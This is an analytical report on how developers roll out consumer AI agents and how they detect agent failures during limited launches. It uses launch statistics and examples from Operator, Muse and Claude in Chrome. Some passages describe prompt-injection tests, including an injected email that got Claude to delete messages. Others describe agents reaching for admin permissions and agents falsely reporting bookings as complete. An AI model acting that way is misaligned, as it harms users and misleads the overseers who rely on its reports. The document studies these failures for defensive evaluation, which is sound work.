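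### Language, computing capacity and customer support

A developer that starts in the United States can test an agent mainly in English. Staff who review failures can read the logs, and the filters that look for prompt injection have to recognise attacks in fewer languages. Meta has treated local language as an obstacle in Europe, arguing that it needed European training data to represent regional terms and culture properly. When Meta AI reached 41 European countries, it supported six languages.

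Language still predicts the order of launches poorly. OpenAI released Operator in Brazil, Japan and South Korea before Ireland, where most people speak English. Meta released Muse in Japan before Singapore, Australia or Britain. If translation had been the main difficulty, both companies would have launched in the English-speaking countries first.

Computing capacity can limit a launch too, but it has little to do with which countries are included. An agent that works through dozens of web pages uses far more capacity than a chatbot giving one answer. Demand reportedly delayed ChatGPT agent for Plus subscribers, and Muse has a weekly usage limit. Companies can control the load through prices and quotas without excluding any country. Google made task mode free in India, which has well over a billion people, while leaving out Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together have fewer than half a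 million.

It is harder to judge from outside how much customer support matters. When an agent orders the wrong item, someone may have to deal with a local shop, in the local language, under local refund law. Meta shifts part of that work to users by warning them at registration that Muse may make mistakes and that they should review what it does. If support were the deciding factor, the companies with the largest international operations should expand fastest. Meta took Muse to Canada within two weeks, but Google, which has served consumers around the world for many years, kept Spark in the United States for longer than OpenAI kept Operator there. OpenAI's $200 plan kept the number of customers small, which would also have made them easier to support.

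### The size of the home market

An American developer already has much of what it needs to launch in the United States. Its staff can use the product for their daily errands, its lawyers know the rules, and potential partners are nearby. OpenAI, for example, worked with the city government of Stockton, California, on making it easier for residents to sign up for public services through Operator. The country also has roughly 340 million people who share a currency and, for the most part, a language, though population alone wouldn't put it first, since the EU has about 450 million.

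Developers have these advantages in their home countries, which is consistent with ByteDance's choice of China for its phone agent. The advantages explain the choice of first country much better than the order of later ones.

### Is it caution about failures?

OpenAI said it was starting Operator with a small audience "to ensure a safe and iterative rollout" and to learn quickly from real use. This explains why it limited the number of users, but not why they all had to be in the United States, since the same number could be spread over several countries. A mixed group might even teach the developer more, because it would run into foreign booking sites sooner.

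A cautious developer could still have reason to start in one country. It can concentrate its reviewers on one language and a few dozen important websites, and it has fewer companies to call if the agent starts making bad bookings. But this reason applies only if the first group of users is small enough to watch closely. Operator's group probably was, but Muse's was not, because Meta offered it free and millions of people signed up within weeks. Meta may still have been cautious about what Muse could do.

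Comparing subscription plans is another way to test the explanation. According to an unconfirmed claim, OpenAI offered dots on a business plan in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK but withheld it from Pro subscribers there. This conflicts with Faisal's report that dots started in selected markets outside the EU. Computer History, a desktop feature, may be a parallel case. OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Business Catatan Rilis*, the release notes for its Business plan, that the feature had become available to Business users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. Those notes cover only that plan, so they don't establish that individual subscribers had to wait longer.

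If OpenAI did divide its European customers this way, differences in legal responsibility would explain it better than fear of the model's mistakes, since the model would make much the same mistakes for an employee in Berlin as for a private subscriber there. A business customer generally decides why to process its data and takes on many of the GDPR's duties itself, while the developer acts on its instructions. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* mentions a contract for business customers that sets out who is responsible for what under the GDPR. With a private subscriber, OpenAI would have to take on more of those duties itself.

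Safety would still matter, though. A business has administrators who can switch off risky features for everyone at once. For example, OpenAI lets them block the ChatGPT plugin that reads and sends Apple Messages. A private subscriber has no administrator, so a cautious developer might reasonably give the same agent to companies first.

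## What can a developer see once people use the agent?

Even a developer that starts with a small group of users, as OpenAI did with Operator, can't watch them directly. It relies on telemetry, the data a product sends back about its use and behavior, and on what users choose to report. Neither reliably shows that a task went wrong, because an agent that makes a mistake often finishes the task and reports success.

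Suppose that in mid-October a user types, "Book dinner for my parents at their favourite restaurant on Friday the 30th." The agent books a table for Saturday the 31st instead. The restaurant's website accepts the booking, and the agent tells the user that everything is arranged.

### What the agent's own records show

The action log is the most detailed record. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many failures are visible only there. In this case the log would show that the agent chose the 31st, and a program could compare that with the date in the request. But if the user had typed "on their anniversary" and the calendar had the wrong date for it, the program would find no mismatch.

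Huo and colleagues describe a more general difficulty, the "oracle problem". An errand can have several acceptable outcomes, so developers can't specify a single correct one in advance and check the agent against it. The log of a long task can also exceed 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. Developers are therefore likely to open a log only after another signal indicates where to look.

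Repeated steps are easier to count. If an agent clicks the same button nine times, it has probably hit a broken page. The count misses mistakes the agent makes without repeating a step, such as choosing the 31st. It also raises false alarms, because an agent waiting for concert tickets is supposed to keep reloading the page.

Permission denials show when an agent tries something it isn't allowed to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude Code, its coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and a safeguard blocked it. Denials can't reveal a mistake that stays within the agent's permissions. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse's Sentinel checks outgoing actions against the permissions the user has given. A booking for Saturday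 instead of Friday would still fit those permissions.

Classifier alerts come from models that detect particular kinds of problems, such as prompt injection or mass deletion, but these models miss some cases. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Claude Code's classifier with synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, say that live monitoring of Gemini Spark lets Google respond to problems such as unintentional data deletion, and that most events flagged in Google's analysis of coding tasks came from misinterpretation or overeagerness, not malice. A classifier trained to spot dangerous actions wouldn't be expected to flag an ordinary restaurant booking, even if the agent had booked the wrong day.

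### What people's reactions add

A refused approval prompt shows that the user objected, but not why. The date may have been wrong, or the user may have seen the price and changed their mind. An edit is more useful because it shows which detail the agent got wrong, as when a user changes the 31st to the 30th. Prompts don't reveal mistakes that the user approves, and some agents don't use them. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, continues without approval once it has started.

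Users can also interrupt the agent or take over its browser. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But other users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). A developer that counted every interruption as a failure would overstate how often the agent fails. Takeovers are even harder to interpret in an agent like Operator, which hands the browser to the user whenever a site needs a password.

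Cancelled bookings and refunds can reveal a mistake after the agent has finished, but people also cancel for other reasons, such as illness. To tell how many cancellations may be due to the agent, a developer could compare its agent's cancellation rate with the rate for bookings that people make themselves. The restaurant or booking site has that second figure, but the developer usually doesn't. The developer may also never find out about a booking the user cancels by phone.

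Complaints can reveal failures that automated monitoring would miss. But developers won't hear from users who don't bother to write, users who blame the restaurant instead of the agent, or outsiders who don't know an agent was involved.

Employees can describe a fault precisely and hand over the log. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and giving it their inboxes and calendars "didn’t always work out as planned" (Sheasha, 2026, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*). But employees aren't typical users, and they could easily miss a fault that only beginners run into. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Almost all of OpenAI's active employees used it every week, while fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used it in the previous four weeks.

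Bug bounties pay outsiders to find security flaws. Meta ran a private programme before the launch and opened it to everyone on launch day. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. A bounty can expose attacks that users haven't yet encountered, but it doesn't encourage anyone to look for ordinary mistakes, such as a dinner booked on the wrong night.

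### One wrong date, noticed early, late or never

How much the developer learns about the parents' dinner depends mostly on when the user notices the mistake. In the table, a user who notices at once catches it at the approval prompt, while a user who notices a week later has already approved the booking and has to change it. In the last case, the user never finds out, because the restaurant finds the parents a table when they turn up on Friday and nobody tells the user about the mistake.

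| Signal | Notices at once | Notices a week later | Never notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The 31st, then a correction | The 31st and a completed booking | The 31st and a completed booking |
| Approval prompt | A refusal or an edited date | An approval | An approval |
| Browser takeover | Possible, if the user corrects the date by hand | None during the errand | None |
| Cancellation or refund | None, because no booking exists yet | A change, unless the user phones the restaurant | None, though the restaurant has a no-show on Saturday |
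| Repeated steps | A second pass through the booking page | A second request, if the user asks the agent to fix it | None |
| Permission denial | None | None | None |
| Classifier alert | None, unless a program compares the dates | None, unless a program compares the dates | None, unless a program compares the dates |
| Complaint | Unlikely | Possible | None from the user |
| Staff feedback | Only if the user is an employee | Only if the user is an employee | None |
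| Bug bounty | None | None | None |

Telemetry can exaggerate the proportion of failures that are harmless. Mistakes that users catch at the prompt waste a few seconds and leave the clearest evidence, but the developer will probably count mistakes that nobody notices as successes.

To turn its count of known failures into a failure rate, a developer needs to know the reporting share, which is the fraction of failures it learns about through any channel. With users' consent, it could estimate this share by checking a random sample of finished errands against the shops' and restaurants' records.

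### Failures that leave little trace

Ordinary software often stops with an error message when something breaks. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong result. The cause may be a bad decision many steps earlier.

A monitoring task can fail without the agent taking a wrong action. Suppose a user asks an agent to watch for cheap flights to Lisbon, and after two days the airline's site logs the agent out. The task stops and the user hears nothing, just as they would if fares had stayed high. The user has no prompt to refuse or booking to cancel. Something similar may have happened to employees testing Muse. *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, a newsletter article, says they told Reuters about monitoring that disabled itself without explanation.

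A developer can catch stopped tasks by having the agent record every check and looking for gaps. For example, the record would show that the agent visited an airline's site on Tuesday, but not whether it read the fares correctly.

When an agent invents a confirmation, its log ends the same way as the log of a successful errand, and the only clue may be a missing booking number. The developer therefore has to check the result independently of what the agent reports. Huo and colleagues mention two benchmarks that already do this, τ-bench and OSWorld, which assess the state an agent leaves a system in as well as its final answer. For a real dinner reservation, a developer can make the same check if a connector lets it look up the booking. Otherwise the agent would have to reopen the booking page or search the user's inbox for the restaurant's email.

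### Why people approve without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of approving by reflex "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so reading them seldom changes the answer. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently do push back when a prompt offers a meaningful choice.

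Anthropic also measured how often people miss a dangerous request. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier would have blocked 89% of the commands.

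The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of Claude Code's prompts with the classifier. People may also read a request to spend $400 more carefully than a line of code. These objections apply less to the decline during sessions, since what the testers had at stake didn't change.

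*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend over months of real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans for the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues couldn't measure the quality of the agents' code, so some of the extra approvals may have been justified by improvements in it.

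The refusal rate is hard to interpret when users approve requests without reading them. If refusals fall from 5% to 3% during a limited launch, the agent may have improved, or users may have stopped reading its requests. Some users also turn off some or all permission requests, which leaves the developer with no response to record for those actions. In Claude Code, 62% of users had at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command.

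Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This suits a programmer who is watching the screen, but doesn't help when an agent books a flight while its user is asleep.

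A consumer agent could ask for approval less often and show the user more each time. Users might read one summary of an errand, with the date, place and price together, more carefully than six separate requests, and the developer would learn more from any edits they made to it.

### What developers have measured in real use

Most published measurements describe how people use agents, not how often the agents fail. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Perplexity's products, focusing on Comet. Personal use made up 55% of queries, professional use 30% and education 16%. The queries were sorted into 90 tasks, and the ten most common accounted for 55% of queries, so the other 80 averaged less than 0.6% each. If a limited launch follows the same pattern, the developer will learn about the common tasks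 faster than the rare ones.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls involved software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share with a human involved is probably below 73%.

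Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. If these were spread evenly, which they aren't, an errand of 20 calls would have about a 15% chance of including one. The share is probably higher for consumer agents, because their users want them to send messages and buy things. Anthropic could not reliably link separate calls into a single task, but a company that runs its own app, as Meta does, can in principle follow an errand from start to finish.

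Johnston and colleagues found that the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more of its agents at once at some point each week. Someone supervising three agents has less time to watch each one, so usage can grow faster than the number of times users usefully interrupt an agent.

The closest published figures to a failure rate are from Claude Code. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions where the user approved actions manually and 2.4% of those where a classifier approved them. Neither percentage applies to ordinary sessions, because Anthropic looked only at flagged ones. Users may also choose different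 approval modes for different kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap.

### What privacy keeps from the developer

A complete log of the parents' dinner would contain their names, their favourite restaurant and an evening when their house will be empty. The parents never agreed to share any of this. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, includes logs that redact or minimise personal information among the components of a trustworthy agent. But if the developer removes the dates as well as the names, it can no longer tell from the log that the agent chose the wrong date.

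Users can also withhold data. Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions with Muse used to train its models. Opting out doesn't necessarily stop all telemetry, but it can reduce what the developer can study. Anthropic took its flagged sessions only from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. If people with sensitive inboxes are more likely to refuse, such a study will underrepresent the tasks where a leak would do the most damage.

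Rules on staff access limit who can look at the data that remains. Muse keeps each user's data in a virtual machine, a separate computer in the cloud. Sheasha explains that it sends out limited data to run the model and for telemetry. According to *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, company policy rather than encryption keeps Meta's employees out of the machine for now. A policy can allow exceptions, such as when a user asks for help with a failed booking, but users have to trust the company to follow it.

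In aggregated analysis, software labels the sessions and researchers see only totals, which avoids much of this problem. OpenAI studied Codex this way, without its researchers reading users' messages. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving method to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. In its study of tool calls, it couldn't check the labels by hand against the underlying data. It also left out any group of similar actions that came from too few customers, which protects those customers but can hide rare failures. In a limited launch, even a fairly common fault may affect too few people to appear in the results.

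Meta plans a much stricter design, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the entire virtual machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. In September, Meta promised it for later in 2026, but it doesn't appear to have been released by early December. Meta recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, to design it. Meta has said it will publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but it hasn't given dates.

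An agent has to read a request before acting on it, so the machine would presumably have to decrypt data inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates data while a program uses it. Meta already uses such hardware for AI features in WhatsApp and says that no unauthorised party, including Meta, can view the data there. The hardware alone doesn't guarantee this. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that compromised users' privacy. The security firm found them before the system launched, and Meta has since patched them.

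Meta hasn't published the design that determines what it could still observe through Confidential VM. It would probably know who has an account, how long each machine runs, how much computing power it uses and whether it crashes. It might also see which websites the machine contacts. Sentinel could keep blocking actions inside the machine and perhaps report how many it blocked, but not what they were. Meta would still receive complaints, staff feedback and bug bounty reports, and shops and payment services would keep their own records of orders and refunds.

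Meta could no longer see the contents of the action log or the wording of approval prompts. Its employees could no longer read the conversation around an alert to decide whether the alert was real. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an article about a Meta chatbot with similar protection, acknowledges that such designs make human review harder but says the trade-off is right.

In the parents' dinner example, Meta might know only that a machine ran for four minutes and contacted a booking site. The user could send the log with a complaint, but only after noticing that the date was wrong.

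## How large and how long must a limited launch be to find a failure?

The fewer failures a developer hears about, the longer it has to run a limited launch to find one. Simple probability gives a rough idea of how long. Suppose an agent makes a particular mistake, such as booking the wrong date, on a fraction p of its tasks, and the outcome of one task doesn't affect the next. A single task avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p, so n tasks all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the mistake happens at least once is therefore

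1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent makes a particular mistake once in 100,000 tasks on average, there is only a 63% chance that the mistake will have happened after 100,000 tasks. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300,000 tasks, or six days at 50,000 tasks a day. The failure rate and daily volume are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

By the same calculation, if the agent completes n tasks without making the mistake, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the chance of seeing no mistakes in n tasks, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np) when the rate p is small, and e^(−3) is about 5%. After 300,000 tasks without the mistake, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000, but can't conclude that it is zero.

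### What happens when few failures reach the developer

The calculations so far are for a developer that learns of every failure. If it learns of only 2%, a mistake that happens once in 100,000 tasks produces an average of one report per 5 million tasks. A 95% chance of at least one report then takes 15 million tasks, or 300 days at 50,000 tasks a day. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed failure rates and reporting shares at the same daily volume.

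| Assumed failure rate | Developer learns of every failure | Developer learns of 20% | Developer learns of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Under 2 hours | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 hours | 3 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 60 days | 300 days | About 8 years |

This developer would learn little from six days without a complaint. If users report 2% of mistakes, 300,000 tasks without a complaint show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 2,000, and at that rate the agent would have made 150 mistakes. The developer could learn as much from fewer tasks by checking them itself. If it compares 3,000 randomly chosen tasks with the shops' and restaurants' records and finds no mistakes, it can conclude that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If it relied on complaints, it would need 150,000 tasks without one to reach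 the same conclusion.

Even with good checks, waiting for very rare failures to occur is slow. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that run several agents together, recommends deliberately disrupting a simulation rather than repeating it many times under normal conditions. Suppose 1 in 1,000 booking pages times out, and the agent invents a confirmation after 1 in 100 timeouts. In ordinary use, this happens once in 100,000 tasks. Testers who force a timeout every time need only about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. But they have to think of testing timeouts first, so a launch is still the better way to find failures nobody anticipated.

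The length of a launch matters separately from the number of tasks. A user who repeats the same flight search every morning adds 30 tasks a month but little new information. A million tasks in July won't show how the agent handles a calendar when the clocks change in autumn. Users may also notice a failure late. If the agent books a dinner three weeks ahead for the wrong date, the user may not find out until the night they planned to go, so complaints about six days of tasks could take a month to arrive.

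### How many failures happen before a fix

A single complaint about a wrong date can look like the user's own slip. Suppose the developer needs D similar reports to recognise a pattern, and r is the reporting share. On average, D/r failures occur before it has enough reports, and more occur while its engineers work on the problem:

expected failures before a fix = D/r + (failures per day × days to fix)

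If D is 5 and r is 2%, an average of about 250 failures occur before the developer recognises the pattern, whatever the size of the launch. Chance alone could put the number anywhere from about 80 to 510.

A small launch mostly spreads these failures over more days. Suppose the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, the developer recognises the pattern after 250 failures, and a fix takes three more days. At 50,000 tasks a day, recognition takes five days and the total reaches 400 failures. At 5,000 tasks a day, recognition takes 50 days and the total is 265. Cutting the launch to a tenth of its size prevents only about a third of the failures, and the fault lasts 53 days instead of eight.

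If the limited launch ends before the fifth report, the agent enters the next stage with the fault. A small launch could even make the fault harder to recognise, because staff may not connect five complaints that arrive over seven weeks. But it can also raise the share of failures that users report, if the developer knows its first users and asks them what went wrong. Raising that share from 2% to 20% would cut the failures before recognition from 250 to 25. In the larger launch, this would reduce total failures to 175, lower than could be achieved by only reducing the number of users.

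Serious failures are different because one report should be enough to start an investigation, and a user whose agent sends their savings to a stranger will almost certainly complain. Most of the preventable harm then occurs while the developer works on a fix, and a small launch does reduce that harm.

### When a faulty update reaches everyone

A small launch also directly limits the harm from a fault that affects many users at once. Suppose an update makes an agent delete calendar events for 1% of its users within an hour, before the developer can withdraw it. 100,000 people would lose events in a product with 10 million users (about as many as had Muse accounts in October 2026), compared with 100 in a launch with 10,000 users. A small launch likewise limits the harm from an attacker who sends one malicious email to every user.

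A developer can keep this protection after the full launch by making each update a canary release. This is harder with agents because an update can arrive in the middle of a task. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the old and new versions of its long-running research agent side by side and moved traffic across gradually, so that tasks in progress could continue. Rolling back an update can also interrupt a task. If the agent has paid for a flight but hasn't yet booked the hotel, the older version needs a record of the flight or has to hand the task back to the user.

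### Comparing an old version with a new one

A canary release can expose a crash within minutes, but a small rise in a rare failure takes much longer to detect. Assume that the old version fails once in 10,000 tasks and the developer wants to know whether the new one fails twice in 10,000. A standard formula gives the number of tasks that each version has to complete:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

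Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from a 5% two-sided test, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference when the rates are equal. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. The result is about 235,000 tasks per group, or 470,000 in total. At 50,000 tasks a day, split evenly, the comparison takes nine or ten days.

An even split would expose half the users to the new version, so a cautious developer might give it only 5% of the tasks. The test would then need fewer tasks on the new version, about 160,000, because the group using the old one would be much larger, but at that smaller share they would take 64 days to complete.

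These numbers again assume that the developer sees every failure. If the developer hears about only 2% of failures, an evenly split comparison would need almost 12 million tasks per group. The developer might do better to track something more common, such as cancelled bookings. Detecting a rise in cancellations from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 tasks per group. Cancellations unrelated to the agent should affect both groups about equally if the developer assigns users to versions at random.

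In practice, the required samples are often larger. If each user gives the agent 20 tasks, and one person's tasks tend to succeed or fail together, those tasks provide less information than 20 tasks from separate people. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (20 − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a user's tasks. If ρ is 0.1, each group needs nearly 700,000 tasks. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant difference also raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%, unless the developer uses a test designed for repeated checks.

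### Why the next country can have a higher failure rate

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for tasks like those in the launch. The people in one country and the websites they use aren't a random sample of the users and websites an agent will encounter later.

A hypothetical agent fails once in 100,000 tasks on sites it handles well and once in 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. If 1% of American tasks involve unfamiliar sites, its overall failure rate in the United States is about 2 in 100,000. In a country where half the tasks involve such sites, the same agent fails about 50 times in 100,000, which is 25 times as often.

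Extending the American launch by another 30 million tasks would give a more precise failure rate for the United States but little information about Chope, the Singaporean booking platform where Muse couldn't cancel Koh's reservation.

Researchers call this a problem of external validity, or whether a result holds in a different setting. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate observed in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation predicts real use less reliably. A developer could do the same when it enters a new country, though it would have to choose the factor by judgement. If it had seen no failures, it would multiply the upper limit from the rule of three instead, since any multiple of zero is zero. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 and a factor of ten, it would plan for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

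The first users can also differ from later ones in the same country. People who join a waitlist are probably more patient with new software and better at giving it instructions. Reid and colleagues add that people may sometimes supervise a pilot more closely than the full launch, which could hide faults that appear once there is less supervision.

If the first users were spread over several countries, checking 3,000 tasks in each would probably reveal a local booking site that the agent can't use, though it wouldn't reveal every rare failure.

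### Anthropic's Chrome pilot

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in Chrome. It limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers of its Max plan. The table is based on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*.

| Date | Who had access | Days since the previous stage | Powers added at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
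| Aug 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First stage | First stage |
| Sept 16 | 10,000 Max subscribers | 21 | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
| Sept 29 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | 13 | Work across several tabs, with a newer model |
| Nov 24 | All Max subscribers | 56 | Scheduled tasks, and plans that Claude can finish without asking again |
| Dec 18 | All paid plans | 24 | Workflows that the user records and Claude repeats |

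If each of the first 1,000 users gave Claude ten tasks a day, the first stage produced 210,000 tasks. A failure that occurs in 1 in 70,000 tasks would then have had a 95% chance of happening at least once. But if users reported 2% of failures, Anthropic would have had a 95% chance of hearing about a failure only if it occurred in at least 1 in 1,400 tasks. On the same assumptions, the second stage produced 1.3 million tasks and lowered that threshold to about 1 in 8,700. A pilot of this size is good at finding common problems, but Anthropic added capabilities at every expansion, which would have made new problems harder to trace, as with Spark and dots.

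Anthropic ran its own tests of whether attackers could hijack the extension, rather than relying on users to find out. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 test cases of prompt injection, covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. In one test without the safeguards, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. The new safeguards stopped this attack.

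Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Every test case contained an attack, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude fails at ordinary tasks. Anthropic also ran the tests in an experimental mode that let Claude act with little supervision, while the default settings asked the user to confirm risky actions. Still, an attacker can try the same trick on thousands of people, so attacks could do a lot of damage even at a much lower success rate.

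Before releasing the extension more widely, Anthropic wanted to get these percentages "much closer to zero". It didn't set a numerical target, and its release notes for the two September expansions list new features but no test results. In November, Anthropic said better results had informed its decision to give all Max subscribers access. Attacks on its new model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards, compared with 7.6% with the old ones. Anthropic used a different test from the one in August, with an automated attacker that could try 100 times in each environment, so the 1.4% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 11.2%. The company acknowledged that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

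A later test shows how much such a criterion depends on the attacks used. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced a full release on paid plans in 2026. The company retired its original test because none of the attacks still worked against its newest models, and it switched to stronger attacks from professional security testers. These succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, about twelve times the rate Anthropic had reported when it expanded access. Some test settings differed, but the gap is large. With the latest safeguards, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

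The full release also changed who approves Claude's actions. By default, a classifier now approves actions it considers safe, though Claude still asks before some costly or irreversible ones, such as purchases, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Evidence from pilot users who approved risky actions themselves is therefore of little use in judging how well this arrangement works.

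### Setting conditions before the launch

Published guidance supports gradual release but leaves much of the design to the developer. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework for agents that recommends controlling a rollout by users, tools and systems. An organisation might start with experienced users, allow only vetted tools, or keep the agent to lower-risk internal systems. None of these limits depends on the country. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). IMDA added case studies in May (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

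Experienced users may be a safer first group, but they are less likely to make beginners' mistakes. A developer that starts with them should include some beginners before relying on the failure rate.

Expansion criteria need numbers to constrain a developer that is eager to expand. For example, a developer could decide in advance to check 30,000 random tasks and expand only if it finds no serious failure. Passing would put the serious failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. To allow one failure and make the same claim, the developer would have to check about 47,000. Qi and colleagues recommend that release decisions also consider how the agent worked, including how often it broke its constraints and whether its logs were complete. An agent that repeatedly tries to exceed its permissions is a reason to delay expansion, even if a safeguard stopped it each time.

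A minimum duration prevents a busy first week from ending the stage too soon. At 50,000 tasks a day, the agent completes 30,000 tasks in less than a day, but the developer still has to wait for users to discover the agent's mistakes. The developer might require a full month of use, followed by three weeks for late complaints. It should start timing the stage again after a major change to the model or its powers, because the earlier results came from what is in effect a different agent.

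A rollback trigger should detect a real rise in failures without reacting too often to random variation. Suppose a developer normally receives an average of one serious complaint a day and withdraws a feature whenever it receives at least five in a day. If complaints arrive independently, chance alone would set off this trigger about once every nine months. If the failure rate rose tenfold, the trigger would have a 97% chance of going off on the first day. If the rate only doubled, it would take 19 days on average. To catch smaller increases sooner, the developer also needs a slower check, such as a weekly comparison of random samples. For severe harm, one confirmed case should be enough to suspend the power that caused it.

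A rollback can remove only some of an agent's abilities. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends systems that automatically reduce an agent's autonomy when they detect a security problem. If a consumer agent starts making bad purchases, its operator could block it from paying but still let it search.

A developer can also limit an agent's powers at the start. The Chrome pilot, for example, blocked financial services sites, which reduced the possible damage for every user. But a launch can't test powers that are withheld from everyone. The developer could later give one of those powers to a random tenth of existing users, with a low spending limit, and compare them with the rest before changing anything else.

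The developer could also admit new users by lottery, with a quota for each country, so that 10,000 users would provide evidence about many languages and booking sites at once. If the law prevents a launch in some countries, the developer can still hold the lottery in the others.

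## What did Meta's US-first launch of Muse reveal?

More seems to be public about Muse's failures than about those of Operator, Gemini Spark or dots, mainly because Reuters obtained posts in which Meta employees described what went wrong. Users, a security researcher and Amazon have also given accounts. Together, these sources cover Muse from before its US launch to its arrival in Britain eleven weeks later.

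### The delay and the safeguards

Meta delayed Muse in April 2026 to make it more secure. On September 8, the day of the American launch, Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said this work had let Muse "cross the threshold" and meet the company's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and model performance. He also said "it is impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake", according to *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Meta hasn't published the requirements, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes they allowed.

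Meta announced four main safeguards. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, which stores the user's data and logins and is inaccessible to other users' agents. Sentinel runs separately from Muse on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. The other two safeguards are approval prompts and an audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do.

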